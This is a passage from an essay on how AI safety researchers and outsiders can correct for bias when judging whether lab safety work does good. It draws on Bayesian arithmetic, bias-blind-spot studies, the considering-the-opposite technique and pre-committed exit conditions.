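An outsider can also learn more from the same people by asking in a better way. Suppose 80% of practitioners whose work is harmful would say it does good, but some of them are hiding doubts, and a promise of confidentiality lowers the share to 60%. One yes given in confidence would then raise the outsider's credence that the work does good to 61%.

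Outsiders can easily miscount the practitioners who have concluded that their own work doesn't do good. They shouldn't count the resignations of Jacob Coxon and David Robinson, for example, because those weren't verdicts on safety research. Oliver Habryka came closer to such a verdict when he closed the Lightcone offices.

The same calculation applies to the labs' critics. Suppose 97% of the staff at a campaign group would call lab safety work harmful if it were harmful, and 90% would call it harmful even if it did good. If one of them calls it harmful, an outsider's credence that the work does good should fall only from 50% to 48%. If one of them says it does good, that credence should rise from 50% to 77%.

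### Better information against bias

These figures reflect only whether a researcher answers yes or no, but researchers also know things that outsiders don't. A biased researcher can therefore be more accurate than an unbiased outsider who knows less.

Statisticians often measure accuracy by the average squared error, which equals the square of the bias plus the variance of the random errors (their standard deviation squared). Suppose an insider's estimates of the work's value are 0.5 units too high on average, and their random errors have a standard deviation of 0.5. The insider's average squared error is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If an outsider's estimates are right on average but have random errors twice as large, the outsider's average squared error is 1. Someone who could consult only one of them should choose the insider, even without correcting for the bias.

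Outsiders do better than insiders in larger groups, because averaging many people's estimates reduces random errors but not a shared bias. The average of four insiders has a squared error of about 0.31, compared with 0.25 for four outsiders. With a hundred people in each group, the figures are 0.25 and 0.01. The outsiders' figures hold only if their errors are independent.

It makes sense to rely on insiders most for what they can observe. A safety researcher can say whether a monitoring tool works, who decided to launch a model, and whether anyone in the discussion changed their mind. But the researcher has no special knowledge of what the Chinese government or a rival lab would have done, and motivated reasoning can most easily bias judgments of this kind.

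An outsider can therefore accept part of a researcher's case and replace the rest. In the toy formula, they could use the researcher's estimate of b, the benefit, but ask people who study the other companies to estimate r, the share of the harm that would happen anyway. With the earlier figures for b and h, lowering r from 0.7 to 0.55 changes the value from +1 to −0.5.

### Correcting one's own estimate

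A researcher who wonders about their own bias already has an estimate and wants to know how much of it to keep, which is easier to work out using odds. A credence of 55% means odds of 55 to 45, or 1.22 to 1, so if bias has inflated the odds by 22%, it accounts for the whole difference between 55% and an even chance. At 70% the odds are 2.33 to 1, so bias would have to more than double them to explain the difference from an even chance, and at 90% it would have to multiply them by nine.

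The experiments give a rough idea of how large a bias is plausible. Each side in the debating competitions moved three or four percentage points from a neutral view, which at around 50% multiplies the odds by about 1.15. Removing a bias of that size would lower a credence of 55% to about 52%, and one of 70% to 67%. In the story about the plane that radar couldn't detect, people who had already invested put the chance of success at 41%, compared with 34% for the others, so their odds were about 1.35 times as high. Removing three separate biases of that size would bring a credence of 70% below 50%, but it would take eight to do the same to 90%.

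This is only a rough guide, because the students were guessing about an imaginary plane and the effects of pay, friendship and sunk costs probably overlap instead of simply multiplying. But it suggests that if a researcher is only slightly confident that the work does good, a modest correction for bias leaves very little of that confidence, and that a researcher who is 90% sure has either good evidence or an unusually large bias.

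Bias can weaken a case without strengthening the opposite one. A researcher who learns that their reasoning was worthless should return to what they believed before it. Someone whose confidence that their work does good rose from 50% to 70% should, after discounting for bias, end up somewhere between the two. They would have reason to go below 50% only if they knew that bias accounted for more than the whole rise. If bias had tripled their odds, the evidence alone would have left them at 44%. But researchers almost never know how much bias has changed their own odds.

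The starting point for a discount can be what the practitioner believed before joining the lab, rather than 50%. A researcher who then thought there was a 65% chance that the work did good, and now thinks it is 80%, would return to 65% if they disregarded everything they had concluded since. One who joined at 40% out of curiosity would return to thinking that the work probably does harm. The earlier estimate is also biased, since people tend to join when they have guessed too high, but it was made before a salary and friends at the lab could influence it.

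People can also discount the same bias twice. A careful researcher may first put the chance that their work does good at 75%, then report 60% to allow for the influence of their company shares and colleagues. An outsider who hears only the 60% and makes a full correction for bias will end up too low. Researchers could prevent this by giving both figures.

### The bias blind spot

Few people make the correction unprompted, because they think other people need it more. In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) described eight common biases, such as taking credit for success and blaming failure on circumstances, to 24 Stanford students without using the word "bias". The students rated how strongly they and the average American showed each one, on a scale from 1 to 9. Their ratings averaged 5.31 for themselves and 6.75 for the average American.

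Stanford students might reason better than the average American, so Pronin and colleagues asked 30 students in another class to compare themselves with their classmates. The students still rated themselves less biased, at 5.05 to their classmates' 5.85, but the gap was smaller. They rated themselves slightly worse than their classmates on procrastination, fear of public speaking, and underestimating how long a task will take, though that difference could have been chance.

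Pronin and colleagues had expected this, because people notice these weaknesses when a deadline passes or their hands start to shake, whereas a biased judgment gives no such signal. Safety researchers may therefore readily admit to late papers and failed experiments while seeing no bias in their belief that their work does good.

In another study, 91 students compared themselves with the average Stanford student on qualities such as dependability and selfishness, and 79 of them rated themselves better than average. They then read that most people overrate themselves in this way, and judged how accurate their own ratings were. Only 19 of the 79 (24%) thought an objective measure would be less flattering, and some thought it would be more flattering. Many of the 79 may have been better than average, but if only about half of the 91 were, more than 30 of the 79 had overrated themselves.

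The samples were small, and the way psychologists ask the question may explain much of the result. *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (2022) also found that people rated themselves as less biased than others, but the best-supported explanation was that they were responding to cues in how the experimenters asked the question. A person who reads that psychologists have found a bias in most people learns only about people in general, so the gap between the ratings may partly reflect sensible use of that information.

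The older explanation is that people use different evidence for themselves and for others. In a review, Pronin (2006) describes a broad tendency to notice bias in other people and overlook it in oneself. Ballantyne explains that people look for bias in their own minds, find only a sincere effort to be fair, and conclude that they succeeded, but judge everyone else by behaviour. In one set of experiments, people still thought others were more biased than they were after reading and hearing detailed reports of the others' thoughts.

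An employee who can't remember ever thinking about the value of their shares may still be influenced by it. Researchers can look for bias that introspection misses by examining their own behaviour as an outsider would. They might check how many of the last ten critical essays they finished reading, how often they have changed their mind about the work in either direction, and whether they saw every lab decision of the past year as confirming what they already thought.

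### Considering the opposite

Trying harder to be fair doesn't help much. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) compared this with a more specific strategy in two experiments. In the first, people with strong opinions about the death penalty read studies of whether it deters murder. Some were told to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Others were told to ask themselves whether they would have rated a study the same way if it had reached the opposite result. Asking this question reduced bias more, and the second experiment, on how people test their impressions of someone's personality, gave a similar result.

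Suppose a lab delays a launch by three weeks after its safety team objects, and the team takes this as evidence of its influence. A member of the team can ask whether they would have thought the team less influential if the lab had launched on schedule. If not, they can't count the delay as evidence of influence, because an event can support a belief only if its absence would have counted against that belief, at least a little.

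The technique has also worked on experts. People's estimates tend to drift towards a number they already have in mind, which psychologists call anchoring. In *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (2000), Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that experts' estimates in a real-world setting drifted less if the experts first listed arguments against the number. A new employee who keeps hearing that 90% of the harm would happen anyway could list arguments against that figure before making their own estimate.

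Considering the opposite can backfire, though. Ballantyne quotes a warning by Norbert Schwarz and colleagues that the harder people try to do it, the more they may convince themselves that they were right. This is probably because someone who struggles to think of a tenth objection takes the struggle as a sign that there are few good ones. A researcher should probably look for the two or three strongest objections and stop there, or ask a critic to supply them. The subjects in the mock lawsuits could find the weaknesses in their own case in a file they had just read, but many of the best objections to a lab's safety work may come from people its staff never talk to.

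The psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke were pessimistic about people's ability to correct their own biases. To do so, people have to know that something is influencing them, understand how it works, want to correct it, and be able to. They usually lack at least one of these, and Wilson and Brekke thought this was true even of psychologists who know the research.

Ballantyne therefore prefers arrangements in which people step aside, as a journal editor does when a friend submits a paper. A researcher can't hand over a career decision in the same way, but could write out the case for and against staying and give it to two informed people with no ties to the lab. It would help if they gave their verdicts before hearing the researcher's, and if the researcher didn't choose people who were sure to agree.

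### Exit conditions written in advance

A researcher can also decide in advance what would make them leave. When Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic, he named some conditions under which he would reconsider. The lawsuit experiments indirectly support deciding this early. A new employee also has less to lose by leaving, and fewer friends at the lab, than they will three years later.

A good condition is an event that is much more likely if the work does harm than if it does good. Suppose a researcher thinks their work has a 70% chance of doing good, and that its value depends largely on whether executives listen to the safety team. They estimate that, in the next year, the lab has a 40% chance of releasing a model over the team's written objection if the work does harm, and a 10% chance if it does good. If the lab releases one, their credence that the work does good should fall to 37%, and they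 should seriously consider leaving. If the year passes without such a release, their credence should rise to 78%. They have to make both estimates at the start, because afterwards they will be tempted to decide that such a release was always likely.

Many conditions for leaving that sound strict would do little. "I'll leave if our model kills thousands of people" would be met too late to be useful. "I'll leave if I conclude that the company has become reckless" relies on the judgment of a future self with more shares and more friends at the company, whose bias the condition was supposed to guard against. Carlsmith's condition about being free to write publicly is easy to check, but it concerns what he can say about AI and gives him little evidence of whether his work does good.

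A lab could also get worse in ten small steps, none of which meets a condition that refers to a single event. To guard against this, a researcher could write a description of the least careful lab they would join today and reread it every year. They would then check whether their current lab is better than the one described, instead of comparing it with how it was last month.

Sometimes a condition turns out to be a mistake. For example, the safety team's written objection might rest on a faulty test, so overruling it would be reasonable. But a condition doesn't constrain a researcher who can cancel it whenever it becomes inconvenient. One solution is to name someone outside the lab at the start who must agree to any change, and to allow changes only before the event that would trigger the condition. That person could also judge whether the event had happened.

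Publishing the conditions makes them more embarrassing to ignore, though it may tempt people to choose conditions they never expect to be met. If forty researchers at a lab published the same condition, its executives would know in advance roughly how many people they could lose by overruling the safety team. The condition might then do some good without anyone having to resign.

Critics can likewise write down in advance what would make them think better of lab safety work. A campaigner might have said in early 2026 that no lab would ever shelve a finished model because of its own safety tests. That October, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for that reason. A campaigner who had named such an event beforehand would have had to reconsider whether safety teams have any influence, and could not so easily have called it a publicity stunt.
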